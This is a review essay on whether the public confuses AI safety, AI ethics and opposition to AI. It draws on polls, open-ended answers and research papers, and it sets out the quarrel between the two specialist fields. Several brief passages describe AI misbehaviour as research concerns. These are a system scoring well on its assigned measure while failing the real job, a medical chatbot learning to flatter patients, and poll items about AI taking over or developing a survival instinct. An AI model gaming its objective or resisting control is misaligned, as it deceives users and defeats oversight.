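# How the public understands AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI

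## What are AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI, and what would count as confusing them?

AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI are three positions in the public argument over artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is work and advocacy to prevent severe harm from AI systems, above all loss of human control over them and catastrophic misuse. AI ethics is work and advocacy on the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, mistreatment of workers and lack of accountability. Opposition to AI is the rejection, for any reason, of AI itself, its spread or the companies behind it.

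People close to the field often complain that everyone else confuses these positions. An essay in the technology publication Reboot, for example, called public discussion of AI risk "horrendously muddled" because it mixes speculative future danger with harm that is happening now. The complaint may be right, but those who make it rarely ask the public what they think. They also assume that the positions are easy to tell apart, which is only partly true.

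### Fears, demands and overlaps

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) calls the difference between the two fields mostly one of emphasis. He says safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control. Their central concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Ethics researchers concentrate on issues raised by present technology: biased systems, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy, and AI's energy use.

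The best-known safety demand is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. They also wanted liability rules for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and new regulators (Fortune, 2023).

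A few days later, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose founders work on the social effects of AI, replied to the letter with a typical ethics demand. DAIR (2023) called for regulation that would require companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and would hold them responsible for their products' outputs.

Opposition to AI is harder to define from a document, because it is an attitude that people hold for many different reasons, not a field of research. The *RESPECT AI Statement*, which Medina-Kim drafted for a community of computing researchers concerned with equity, is a small, clear example. It strongly discourages any use of AI to produce research, including to analyze data and review literature. Other opponents want much more than a refusal within one profession.

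| Position | Main fear | Example of a demand | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Loss of human control; catastrophic misuse | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Safety and alignment researchers, the Future of Life Institute, some people inside AI companies |
| AI ethics | Bias, loss of privacy, exploited workers, unaccountable companies | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design | Researchers on fairness and accountability, DAIR |
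| Opposition to AI | Varies with the person: lost work, degraded culture, corporate power, or any fear from the rows above | No use of AI to produce research | Anyone who rejects AI, whatever the reason |

One person can hold all three views without contradiction. A nurse might think that a future system could escape human control, object to software that wrongly denies patients treatment, and refuse to use a chatbot. The RESPECT statement belongs in two rows of the table, since its main ground for refusing AI is that the tools produce inaccurate and prejudicial information about minorities. FAccT is the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In June 2023, members of its community wrote that their research shows how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems, treating resistance as an ordinary option for an ethics researcher.

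The pause letter is a borderline case in the other direction. It looks like opposition because it demands that something stop, but in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute denied wanting to halt all AI research or systems already on the market, so a signatory could be an enthusiastic user of GPT-4.

Some demands, such as independent testing, fit both AI safety and AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's remark that outside review might at some point be needed before companies train new systems, and replied that it was needed now. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group*, whose members hold that present harms and neglected future risks both need urgent attention, put the evaluation of AI systems among its first recommendations in June 2023. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*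 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that researchers in both fields want more rigorous evaluations, but that ethics researchers look for unfair outcomes while safety researchers look for misuse, fragility and capabilities that nobody can control. Support for independent testing therefore doesn't show which position a member of the public holds.

### How safety and ethics researchers came apart

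AI safety and AI ethics have older roots in engineering and the study of technology, but they took their present form from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be disastrous for them. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from scoring well on its assigned measure while failing at the job the measure stands for. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and gained two conferences of its own in 2018, FAccT and AIES (the conference on AI, Ethics and Society). When a system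 does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect institutions and data that carry old inequalities into new software.

By 2022 journalists were writing about the ill feeling between the two camps. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) contrasts teams working on privacy and bias with teams working on "alignment", the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what people actually want, and reports that the two sometimes strongly dislike each other. That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, told students in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" sound like synonyms to an outsider. He said he had needed to learn that ethics and alignment are two communities that "despise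 each other".

The open letters of 2023 brought the quarrel to a much larger audience. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR accused the letter's promoters of fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds, and of ignoring exploited workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power. It also called longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, a dangerous ideology. DAIR did agree with some of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Two months later, a one-sentence statement placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories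 included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced systems (Goudarzi, 2023). The FAccT statement followed within weeks, and its signatories included two former White House advisers, according to VentureBeat.

Most of the dispute is about attention and money. Ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws both away from people whom AI is already hurting. Häggström points out that this is an empirical question, since interest in one field could just as well increase interest in the other. He also found the hostility in the literature more one-sided than Aaronson's joke implies, with calls for the other side to be quiet coming overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Häggström says his sympathies are with safety, so this finding would need checking by someone else.

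Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 research papers, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics. They had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two, and they checked a subset by hand. Ethics papers rejected the other field's outlook about four times as often as safety papers did, though this was rare in both (1.48% against 0.34%). The researchers classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which is too harsh a word because the category includes technical papers that had no reason to discuss the other field.

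AI safety and AI ethics are professionally divided, but many researchers straddle the divide. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But they classified papers and authors by keywords, and by that measure 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

### Why two camps are too few

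In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) accept that the conflict exists but reject the usual picture of it, in which one camp cares about social harms, thinks the causes are social and regards recent AI progress as hype. The other camp cares about extinction, thinks the problem is technical and believes the claims made for recent progress. They call this picture a caricature and describe it at length only because people act on it.

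They find real differences beneath the stereotypes. The deepest is probably about likelihood. Safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable AI agents will become possible if development continues, while ethics researchers generally consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about urgency and funding follows from this disagreement. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Both groups want stronger regulation and believe that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

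Two camps are too few to describe views on AI, because people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models for anyone to download. A person's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answer to the others. Some groups also belong to neither camp, among them open-source developers, security professionals, regulators, people in poorer countries, and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and see regulation as the main threat. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counts three factions, which is better than two but still too few.

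Bristow and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with examples, but they do not measure how many people hold mixed views, so they do not refute the divide in the publication data. But if experts do not fall neatly into camps, a layperson who fails to sort them that way is not necessarily confused.

Experts also misplace one another. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one: What is "AI Safety"?*, David Scott Krueger, a safety researcher who was a founding research director at the British government's AI institute, half-jokingly imagines future historians puzzling over the present debate. In his account, ethics people mistake safety people for accelerationists and hate them, accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists and hate them, and safety people want to be friends with both. Häggström similarly found that commentators had proposed every possible pairing of the three groups against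 the remaining one. In a public debate in June 2023, the organisers put an accelerationist and an ethics researcher on one team, against two people worried about existential risk. Häggström would ally ethics with safety. The ethics writer Émile Torres groups safety people with accelerationists, arguing that both descend from the same futurist movements and will join forces again once they think AI is under control.

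Torres's grouping is contestable but has some basis. Häggström concedes that the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and then kept racing to build more powerful systems.

The meanings of the terms have also changed. Krueger recalls that safety researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015, and he thinks they wanted to gain respectability by including ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later preferred "alignment", to distinguish the extinction problem, and then "AI safety" moved back towards its narrower meaning. A researcher recently told Krueger that he worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same man might have said the reverse five years earlier.

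### Four kinds of conflation

Conflation means treating two or more of these positions as one. People can do this in four different ways, and evidence of one is often not evidence of the others.

The simplest kind of confusion is not knowing the labels. Aaronson, a distinguished computer scientist, did not know them until he changed jobs, but he understood the issues once someone explained them. Researchers can test for this by asking people whether they have heard of "AI safety" or "AI ethics", then asking them to define the terms or match them with descriptions. The second question is needed because "AI safety" is made of everyday words, so people may think they recognise the term even if they have never seen it before.

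Some people hold the concerns together as one general worry about AI. Pollsters find that those who worry about one kind of harm tend to worry about the others. This shows up as correlated answers, or as a single reply that mentions jobs, privacy and extinction. People can hold several concerns at once without confusing them. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, has said that he considers replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but that bias still needs to be confronted urgently. Evidence of confusion would have to show that people cannot separate the risks when a question gives them reason to, for instance by asking which risks a particular law would reduce.

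A third possibility is that people attribute to a group views it does not hold. For example, someone who believes that the signatories of the pause letter wanted to ban all AI is mistaken, as the institute's own explanation shows. This third possibility best fits the word "confusion". Detecting it requires comparing what the public thinks safety or ethics researchers believe with what those researchers report believing. A poll of the public's own worries measures neither. The comparison also has to allow for disagreement within each group, since otherwise the analyst will mark respondents wrong for not repeating a stereotype.

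Finally, people who know the difference may merge the groups deliberately, some as allies and others as opponents. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who urged those who want less racist AI and those who fear being killed by it to get on the same side, because neither will get what they want while companies cannot control their systems. Krueger accuses the Trump administration and technology interests of tying "AI safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. Surveys of the public cannot settle such a charge because it concerns intent. The evidence has to come from speeches, strategy papers and coalition documents, ideally ones in which the same speaker separates the groups on one occasion and merges them on another.

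Deliberate merging can give an audience mistaken beliefs, and so can an honest choice of emphasis. A frame is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message or news story puts first. The Reuters headline about the pause letter led with experts disowning a "Musk-backed campaign", so readers learned of Elon Musk's support before they learned what the signatories wanted. To test whether such an opening changes what readers believe about safety researchers, an experiment can give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers afterwards.

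## Do people recognise these labels, and what do they take "safe AI" to mean?

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking the public whether they have heard of "AI safety" or "AI ethics", or what they think of either. There also seems to be no such survey about "doomer", a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction, or PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful systems. The available indirect evidence is a careful survey about a related movement and several large collections of answers in which people explain in their own words what worries them about AI.

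### Who has heard of the movement, and who has heard of the danger

The neighbouring movement is effective altruism, whose followers use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, tracks awareness of the movement in its Pulse survey. The second wave, apparently the latest published, covered about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Rethink Priorities adjusted the results to match the adult population on age, sex, income, education, party and several other characteristics.

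People often claim to have heard of things they haven't, and Pulse corrects for this in stages. Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a list, and an estimated 12% of adults would pick effective altruism. But the list also included "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented, and 8% claimed to have heard of it. Respondents who picked effective altruism were then asked whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it. The researchers ignored definitions copied from the internet and judged the rest by two standards. The permissive standard accepted vague allusions to the movement's core ideas, while the strict one required a clear reference to those ideas or to people associated with the movement. Only 1 to 2% of adults passed the permissive standard, and about 1% or fewer passed the strict one.

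The explanations lower the estimate of awareness more than the invented term does. Subtracting 8% from 12% would leave 4%, which is still at least twice the permissive estimate. The test may slightly underestimate awareness, because someone who has come across the name but cannot define it counts as unaware.

A comment on *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, a 2022 forerunner of Pulse, pointed out that comparing terms is useful even if you distrust the absolute figures. In the 2025 wave, longtermism had 5% recognition, less than the invented term. "Effective giving" had 21%, but Rethink Priorities suspects that most of those people recognised the general idea of giving effectively and had never encountered the formal practice of comparing charities by cost-effectiveness. A survey that only listed "AI safety" would have the same problem.

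Awareness of the movement's people and organisations was also low. Only around 1 to 2% of respondents recognised Nick Bostrom, one of the writers to whom scholars trace AI safety, about the same as for a made-up name. Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, was recognised by 4%. But 62% recognised OpenAI, almost as many as recognised Doctors Without Borders, and 18% recognised its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rethink Priorities classes OpenAI as related to effective altruism because the movement has links with AI safety and because some past or present OpenAI board members were reportedly motivated by the movement's principles. Most people presumably know OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT, so the 62% is not evidence that they know about AI safety.

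Effective altruism is only a proxy for the safety movement. The description Pulse showed respondents lists global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, and mentions AI only as an example of a long-term risk. People can also work on preventing an AI disaster without being effective altruists, or fear AI without having heard of effective altruism. The results are not proof, but they make it likely that few Americans know AI safety as an organised movement. The fieldwork is now about eighteen months old.

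More people seem to know about the risk of extinction from AI than about the movement. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of this risk, asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counted anyone who wrote AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto reports that the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The surveys were small, with about 300 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, and Otto calls the method rough because some participants did not take every question seriously. Still, the rise from 15% to 24% is larger than sampling error would normally produce.

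Pollsters sometimes apply the safety label to the public. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These voters agreed with policies that safety advocates tend to like, but most of them may never have heard of the movement that the title implies they support. Most of the evidence on public understanding has a similar limit, because pollsters ask about AI, its risks and the rules for it, but hardly ever about AI safety as a cause.

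### Why people call AI unsafe

The best evidence on what ordinary people mean by "safe" AI comes from Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). The polling company surveyed its online panel between April and August 2025 and found that 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, while 19% did. It also asked respondents to answer the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" in their own words. AI software helped sort the 4,565 typed answers into themes, and staff reviewed the results. Each answer counted once, under the concern it expressed most strongly.

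| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share of answers | Closest specialist field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information and mistakes | 21% | Either |
| Malicious use | 14% | AI safety if the harm is catastrophic, otherwise AI ethics |
| Weak control and regulation | 12% | Either |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | AI ethics, loosely |
| Job losses and economic effects | 9% | AI ethics |
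| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% | AI ethics |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | AI safety |
| Privacy and data security | 7% | AI ethics |
| Biased programming and output | 7% | AI ethics |
| Environmental damage | 2% | AI ethics |
| Cheating and harm to education | 1% | AI ethics, loosely |

The right-hand column is a rough classification and not part of Civiqs' coding. It places only 8% of the answers clearly in AI safety, while 33% concern jobs, deepfakes, privacy, bias or the environment, all familiar subjects in AI ethics. In everyday speech, "unsafe" seems to cover almost anything bad that AI might do.

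The question invited people to name whatever they disliked about AI and supplied the word "unsafe" for it. It did not ask them to separate safety from ethics, so their answers do not prove that the public confuses the two. Civiqs also left out a small group of respondents who did not think AI was unsafe or who expressed confusion or uncertainty. This is reasonable for a study of concerns, but it means that the percentages cannot show how many people were confused.

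Some respondents drew distinctions that a specialist would recognise. One wrote, "It's not that I'm concerned about the safety", and said their main worry was environmental impact. Civiqs still counted this answer among the reasons for considering AI unsafe. Another thought AI was not developed enough to be a problem now but might escape its makers' control in 10 to 15 years. A third was not afraid of AI, only of "capitalists who want to replace workers with it".

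In other cases, people use the same word as specialists but mean something different. Many respondents who complained of bias thought that programmers were putting their politics into the software, and these complaints came from both left and right. Researchers in AI ethics more often use "bias" to mean that a system treats some groups of people unfairly. So a respondent who says that AI is biased may be closer to an opponent of AI ethics than to a supporter.

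The wording of the question also affects which concerns come first. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and asked about risk to society instead of safety. Among the 57% who rated the risks as high, the most common reason was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), trouble controlling AI (17%) and use for crime or other bad ends (11%). In the Civiqs survey, dependence and lost skills came fourth. "Unsafe" may make people think of a faulty product, and "risks for society" of gradual decline, though the two organisations also chose and sorted their answers differently.

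People outside the United States also worry most about AI making mistakes, at least if they already use it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that Claude, the company's chatbot, conducted with 80,508 of its users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude also classified their answers. Unreliability was the most common worry (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The interviewees were all users of one company's product, so they don't represent the world's public.

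Suppose someone answers the Civiqs question with "it gives wrong medical advice". To that person this is a safety problem because a patient could get hurt, which is the same reason people call a car or a drug unsafe. The answer would probably go under mistakes, the largest theme. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which sorts AI researchers' worries, puts confident wrong answers under "performance" and has separate categories for "safety", "alignment and control" and "existential risk". An ethics researcher would ask whether the advice is worse for some patients than for others, and who is liable. A safety researcher might regard it as an ordinary reliability problem, unless the system had learned to tell patients what they wanted to hear, which would be a small example of a badly specified objective.

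The speaker and the specialists can agree completely about the bad advice, even though the speaker starts from the injury and the specialists sort problems by cause, scale or who is harmed. The answer is not evidence that the speaker supports the AI safety movement or is confused.

### How many people mean loss of control

Of the public's worries about AI, losing control over it is the closest to the safety movement's main concern. Estimates of the share of people who raise it range from about 3% to more than 20%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they sorted the answers.

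The polling company YouGov found one of the higher figures for people raising existential risk. In April 2026 it used an AI interviewer to question 1,184 Americans, starting with what they would want to say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Each conversation could have up to 12 questions, and one person's answers could count towards several of the 13 themes. One in five people raised "long term existential risk", the theme that drew the most negative feeling, while 63% talked about everyday uses, 29% about work and 21% about privacy.

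However, the category is much wider than its name. It covers AI escaping human control, but also AI becoming a weapon, changes in who holds power and large-scale harm of any kind. YouGov's only quotation for it comes from a man who expects AI to change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which is not a prediction of extinction or even necessarily of harm. The participants had also chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, and YouGov says they do not represent the country.

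By contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3.4% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked for the one thing about AI that most worried them. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the open question about worries. Team members sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three codes.

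The paper cites the 3.4% to counter AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. The figure does show that few of these researchers put extinction first, but it depends on a narrow coding of their answers. Worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were coded separately. Including them would bring the total to about 10%, or less if some answers had more than one code. A researcher may also take extinction seriously but worry more about something else.

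Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% vs 1%), and less likely to worry about hype (2% vs 10%). The survey did not define AGI, but the term generally means AI that can match humans at most kinds of mental work. This fits Bristow and colleagues' argument that the two fields differ most deeply over what is likely to happen.

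O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the public, and found that both groups chose the same top three negative effects of AI: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's answers came from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which people chose from a fixed list. Nobody asked the public the open question, so the study cannot show how many would have named extinction unprompted. Researchers and the public differed much more on benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought that AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

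| Who answered | What the question was about | Share | What the category covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in many countries (O'Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% | Existential risk, with alignment and control counted separately |
| US voters who gave a reason (Civiqs) | How AI is unsafe | 8% | Autonomous or superintelligent AI |
| US adults who rate AI's risks as high (Pew Research Center) | Why they do so | 17% | People's ability to control AI, including slow regulation |
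| Americans who opted in to an AI interview (YouGov) | Message to AI company leaders | 20% | Loss of control, weapons, shifts in power, large-scale harm |
| US users of Prolific (Otto) | Three likely causes of human extinction | 24% | Any mention of AI, robots or computers |

Pew's percentage is a share of the people who rated the risks as high, and is equivalent to about 10% of all adults. That is close to the Civiqs result, even though Pew's category includes complaints about slow legislation. It seems fair to guess that about one in ten Americans volunteer loss of control as their main worry when the question does not mention extinction. Many more might agree that it is a danger if a pollster named it.

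Films supply much of the imagery for this fear. Civiqs reports that a large number of respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in it. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that a notable share of Pew's open-ended answers referred to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It is hard to tell how literally people mean these references. They may be a quick way of saying that machines could stop obeying us, which safety researchers also fear, or people may expect armed robots. Neither poll seems to have asked a follow-up question to find out.

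### Safe as meaning that somebody is in charge

When people describe what would make AI safe, they often talk about supervision, whatever the particular harm. In an early example from June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) asked 1,000 Americans, matched to the census on gender, age, income and region, to finish a sentence about what they would want to ensure if AI is to be safe for the public. They could write their own endings, but mostly they chose between two at a time. Software then ranked the endings by how often they were chosen.

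Statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest on average. The top statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand was "a huge concern". The second was that there should be sufficient regulation. Misuse ranked highest among the categories about particular risks. Statements about advanced AI, such as systems taking over or developing a survival instinct, ranked sixth of 15 categories, ahead of diversity and inclusion and of social and economic effects.

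The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The method may exaggerate this preference, because voters can find little to object to in a broad statement, such as one that AI should help people and not hurt them. Such a statement should therefore win more contests than one about a single danger. The organisers also wrote 92 of the 136 statements, although the top five all came from participants. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the findings, and the organisers wanted results that could guide tests of systems like OpenAI's.

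They also removed statements that companies could not act on. One example they give is from a participant who, when asked how to make AI safe, replied that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing such answers made sense for an exercise meant to advise developers, but it left opposition to AI out of the ranking, so the result doesn't show how many participants held that view.

People still wanted AI to be supervised almost three years later. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026 for *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the damage misinformation and deepfakes do to truth. The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed" about AI. One 28-year-old man called it really helpful but very dangerous if used wrongly, and said he did not know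 how much longer he could support it.

Most interviewees had little to say about particular AI companies because they could not tell the companies apart. This adds to Pulse's finding about recognition, since people can know OpenAI's name without knowing how it differs from its competitors. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, surveillance and profit. Several praised Anthropic for refusing to work with the government on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is an ethical judgement, though some of them might also call it a judgement about safety.

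People drew finer distinctions when Slingshot Strategies gave them a concrete case. They leaned against AI in warfare generally, but more supported than opposed AI processing targeting data in Iran, and they distinguished between AI that analyses information and AI that makes the decision. This is modest evidence that people can separate one use of AI from another. It also suggests that people may change their answers to general questions once they know the details.

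A woman of 55 or older told YouGov in an interview that she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, that it was already beginning to write its own code, and that she did not want Elon Musk or Sam Altman deciding how her government should act. An analyst could class her answer as enthusiasm, concern about safety or concern about corporate power, and she does not sound confused about any of these. YouGov summarises the overall message of its interviews as "not anti-AI", but people who volunteer to talk to an AI interviewer are probably friendlier to the technology than most.

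### Preventing disasters and restricting chatbots

"Safe AI" has two everyday senses, and a system can be safe in one sense but not the other. The first is about preventing disasters, such as a system that people cannot shut down or one that helps somebody make a weapon capable of killing thousands. The second is about what a chatbot may say, and covers insults, sexual content, medical claims, political opinions and conversations with children.

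Safety also differs from accuracy. Safety researchers would consider a chatbot that gives correct instructions for making a dangerous pathogen far more dangerous than one that invents a legal case. Refusing to give those instructions is safety in both senses, because it restricts what the chatbot says in order to prevent a disaster. Other restrictions, such as a ban on swearing, have nothing to do with preventing disasters.

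In 2023 the public seemed to favour restrictions on AI. The third-highest statement in the Collective Intelligence Project's ranking called for AI to check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse to answer harmful questions. The two least popular statements were that AI should run wild without regulations or disclaimers, and that AI systems should be "free to speak as they wish just like people are". Protecting the vulnerable is also a common theme in YouGov's more recent interviews. One participant told AI companies that they had an immense responsibility towards children who use their products.

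But people who support rules against "harmful content" in general disagree about what is harmful. Those who told Civiqs that programmers slip their politics into AI might well see some content restrictions as the danger. They could want an off switch for the most powerful systems, as 86% of voters did in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and still resent a chatbot that refuses to discuss immigration. A poll that asked whether AI should be "safe" would count them as supporting both the off switch and the content restrictions.

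AI researchers also use the word loosely. O'Donovan and colleagues classed 1.6% of the researchers' answers as unspecified fears about AI being unsafe. One respondent warned that AGI was approaching and that "we are not ready in terms of safety", without explaining what being ready would involve.

To separate the two senses, a survey could ask people, for example, whether the law should require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and whether chatbots should refuse to discuss offensive or politically sensitive subjects. It could then ask which of these two measures they associate with the phrase "AI safety". If many chose the second, they would be likely to misunderstand campaigners who use the phrase to mean preventing extinction, a problem that none of the existing polls can detect.

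## Do people treat catastrophic and everyday risks as separate concerns?

Most people distinguish between catastrophic and everyday risks from AI but don't see them as competing concerns. Those who worry about one kind usually worry about the other, and many agree with statements from both sides of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics specialists. People generally consider everyday harms more likely and rank them as the greater concern.

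### Agreeing with both sides of the quarrel

The clearest evidence comes from Pulse, a Rethink Priorities survey of Americans. In its early 2025 wave, 2,818 respondents rated their agreement with several statements about AI on a scale from -3 to +3. Each respondent saw one of two versions of the statement about AI ethics.

| Statement | What it claimed | Who saw it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations are a concern | Half | 1.4 |
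| AI poses significant danger | AI could do severe harm | Everyone | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Those ethical problems deserve the focus, ahead of more speculative harms | The other half | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | Developers should speed up to gain AI's benefits instead of focusing on risks | Everyone | -0.3 |

Averages can make people look worried about both kinds of risk when each person worries about only one. Suppose half the respondents cared only about catastrophe and gave +3 to the danger statement and 0 to the ethics statement, while the other half did the reverse. Both statements would average +1.5.

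In Pulse, people who agreed more strongly that AI is dangerous also tended to agree more strongly with the ethics statement, whichever version they saw. This held even for "Ethics over speculation", which plays down the severe dangers they had just acknowledged. These correlations rule out a public divided between the two concerns, because the people who agreed most with one statement would then agree least with the other. Older people, women and Democrats tended to agree more with all the risk statements, so there was no sign of one group concerned about catastrophe and another about ethics.

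Rethink Priorities thinks the answers reflect a broad tendency to worry about many AI risks, in contrast to the "siloed attitudes" of advocates who focus on one kind of risk and sometimes disparage those who focus on the other. Responses to the two versions of the ethics statement support this reading. When the researchers removed the comparison with speculative harms, average agreement rose from 1.0 to 1.4, and the correlation with the danger statement became stronger. The rise also suggests that respondents read the statement with some care, and that some people who care about bias dislike being told to care about it instead of something else. If respondents had reacted only to the mention of bias and privacy, both versions should have scored about the same.

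"Ethics over speculation" still scored 1.0, well above zero, but it combines two claims. Someone could agree with it because they think bias matters and ignore the part about speculation. The score is therefore poor evidence that the public sides with the ethics researchers.

The positive correlations can't be mainly due to some people's tendency to agree with almost any survey statement. If they were, those who agreed most with the risk statements would also have agreed most with accelerating AI, but they agreed with it less. Rethink Priorities estimates that over two-thirds of US adults would rate the risk statements above the acceleration one. The tendency may still have inflated the positive correlations somewhat, because a real dislike of acceleration could outweigh it without removing it.

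So there does seem to be a general worry about AI, but its source is less clear. It could be a judgement about the technology, distrust of the companies that make it, or a gloomy view of the future in general. The correlation also does not show that people cannot tell the risks apart, since Pulse had no questions that required them to sort AI harms by cause or say which harms a particular rule would prevent.

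### Sixteen worries with something in common

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller survey that covered many more risks. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The problems ranged from low-quality AI content to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything.

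Every worry correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.48. Factor analysis is used to look for a few underlying tendencies that could explain many answers. In this case, one factor accounted for about half of the variation.

The study presents the average correlation and the factor analysis as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern, but they show nearly the same thing. If 16 questions have an average correlation of 0.48, a single common component will account for about (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation. The factor analysis mainly adds that no second factor was close to the first in size.

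A correlation of 0.48 is substantial, but its square is 0.23, so how much someone fears one of these problems accounts, on average, for less than a quarter of the variation in how much they fear another. All 16 questions run in the same direction, so participants who habitually pick high numbers would make every correlation positive. The study had no question like Pulse's acceleration statement to detect this habit. It supports the Pulse result but would be weak evidence on its own.

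Misinformation ranked first among the worries, followed by scams and manipulation, then AI used for authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked 13th, and the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer came last by a clear margin. Most of the differences between the worries ranked below the top three and above last place are small enough to be chance, so ranking 13th is weaker evidence of low concern than it might seem. Average concern about superintelligence was still above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned".

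This order mixes concerns from AI safety and AI ethics, and neither field's concerns consistently rank higher. Autonomous weapons (6th) and handing more and more control to AI (7th) came above bias and discrimination (10th) and inequality (11th).

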